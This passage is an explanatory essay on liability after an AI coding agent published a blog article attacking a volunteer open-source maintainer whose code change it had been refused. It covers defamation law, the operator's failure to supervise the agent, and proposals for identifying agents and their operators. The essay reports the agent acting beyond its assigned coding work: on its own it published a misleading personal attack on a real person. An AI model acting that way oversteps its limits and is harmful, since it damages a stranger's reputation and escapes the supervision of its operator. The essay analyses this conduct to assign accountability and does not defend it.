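The statement that the maintainer closed the request without a technical review is true, and the remarks about gatekeeping are insults, so neither could support a lawsuit. The claim that he had decided AI agents were unwelcome is misleading and can be checked, but it would be difficult to show that it lowered his reputation, because many programmers would think no less of a maintainer who turned bots away.

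The claims about insecurity and fear have a better chance of supporting a defamation suit, although courts often treat guesses about motive as opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt every statement presented as opinion from defamation law. Even a writer who gives the facts behind an opinion can imply something false if those facts are wrong or incomplete.

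The agent's comparison of the two speed improvements left out that Shambaugh had found the larger one himself. A reader could conclude that he had rejected better code to protect his own record, which would be a serious failing in someone who maintains a project for others. That implied accusation is probably his strongest basis for a defamation claim, though a court might still decide that readers would recognise the whole article as a rant.

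He would also have to prove fault and harm. A volunteer maintainer is more likely to count as a private person than as a public figure, and the publicity that followed the attack would not normally change this, because a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them. As a private person, he would need to prove only negligence. Harm may be the bigger obstacle, since he says his reply has contained the damage for now.

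The HIIG essay points out that this kind of harm can grow after publication. Search engines indexed the article, journalists wrote about it, and other AI systems may repeat its claims. The essay also suggests that readers may find automated text more credible than a person's because it seems objective. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest otherwise for headlines labelled as AI-generated, but an article may lose its label when other programs summarise it.

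### What the operator might owe

The operator said that when the agent reported a comment, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". If that is true, it suggests that they did not dictate the agent's responses, but also that they chose not to supervise them.

The operator's statement supports the claim that the operator didn't choose the article's words, so it weakens any case based on responsibility for content. It would also make actual malice hard to prove, for the same reason that malice is hard to prove against an outlet that publishes articles nobody has read. A defence lawyer would add that the operator was talking about replies to comments on code and never gave permission for an article about a maintainer's character.

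But the same reply is strong evidence of a failure to supervise, and publishing was part of the work the operator had assigned. If a shop owner told an assistant to answer every complaint without asking, and the assistant put up a poster attacking a customer, few people would accept that the owner had nothing to do with it. An agent is not an employee, so a court could not apply employment law directly, but it could treat the agent as a tool that the operator used carelessly.

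A reasonable operator would at least hold any post that named a real person until they had read it. If the agent wrote four posts a day, one of which named someone, and reading that post took five minutes, the reviews would take about half an hour a week. That is little time to spend on preventing a public attack on a stranger. An operator unwilling to do this could have left the agent without a blog.

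After learning of the attack, the operator should have taken the article down, published a correction and given Shambaugh a full log of the agent's instructions. Telling the agent to "act more professional" was not enough. The takedown and correction would have taken minutes, and the log would have let Shambaugh see what had happened. These were moral duties whether or not the article was defamatory, because the operator had exposed him to an unfair attack and was the person best able to end it. A legal duty to pay damages would depend on uncertain questions of opinion, fault and harm.

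The makers of the agent software and the developer of the model may share some responsibility. If the software allowed publishing without approval by default, its makers could have made approval the default. The model's developer could train it to refuse to write personal attacks during a coding task. But neither knew that this agent had a blog or had stopped consulting its operator, so the operator seems to bear the largest share.

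### Identifying agents and their operators

None of these duties helps a victim who cannot find the operator. Shambaugh has called for rules that identify AI agents, link them to their owners, make the owners liable and require platforms to enforce the rules. The EU has already moved in this direction. Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50(1), the provider (the company or person who supplies the agent) must design any agent that deals with people so that it discloses that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This duty is separate from the rule on published text.

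Requiring agents to publicly name their users could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An exiled dissident might use an agent to translate and post reports from a country where her family still lives. If the agent had to name her, she would probably stop using it or switch to one that broke the rule. American law has long protected anonymous political writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

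An operator can be accountable without being publicly named. A platform could keep a verified contact for each automated account and disclose it only under a court order. American courts already treat anonymous human writers in a similar way. Under the test from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which many states follow in some form, a plaintiff must try to notify the writer, identify the statements and produce evidence of defamation before a judge will unmask the writer. A dissident who runs such an account would still depend on the platform's security and on the honesty of the courts that could demand her name.

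A victim often does not need to know the operator's name. When Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward, he offered a way to do it anonymously. The operator would send him a unique key in a private message, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts to prove they controlled it. A platform could use this method to make sure every agent has an operator who can be reached. A victim could then ask the operator to remove an article, but would still need the operator's real identity to sue.

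GitHub's terms already make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions, but that person has to provide little more than a valid email address. A stricter platform could suspend an agent whose operator did not answer a complaint within, say, 48 hours. The platform would only have to decide whether anyone was in charge of the agent, not whether the disputed post was defamatory. People could file complaints to silence agents they disliked, so an operator who replied would need to be able to keep the post online.

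Platforms would also have to tell agents from people. Suppose a site has ten million human users and its software wrongly classifies 0.1% of them as agents. The site would ask 10,000 people to prove they are human, and some would have to choose between showing identification and losing their account. Checking everyone's identity would avoid singling them out, but it would end anonymity for all ten million. A platform could challenge fewer people by acting only on accounts that attract complaints, but it would miss harmful agents that nobody reports.

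Freely downloadable models make enforcement much harder. The European Commission applies Article 50 to open-source AI systems, but not to components, such as models and tools, that people can combine into a system. Developers of those components are only encouraged to help. Anyone with an agent's code can delete the line that makes it identify itself. And when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record that a court could order it to produce.

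An agent still needs other people's services to reach an audience. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to submit code, and an agent that sends emails needs an email provider. A rule for those services would work whichever model the agent used. It would not catch someone who ran a blog on their own server abroad, or who copied an agent's text and posted it by hand.

Careless operators are more likely to comply than malicious ones, which limits what identification could achieve. But if MJ Rathbun's operator has told the truth, they were careless, and a working contact address might have led to the article's removal on the first day. On large platforms, requiring a verified, private contact for automated accounts seems worth the modest burden. Requiring every agent to name its owner in public would burden anonymous speakers much more and add little protection against determined attackers, who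 would give a false name.
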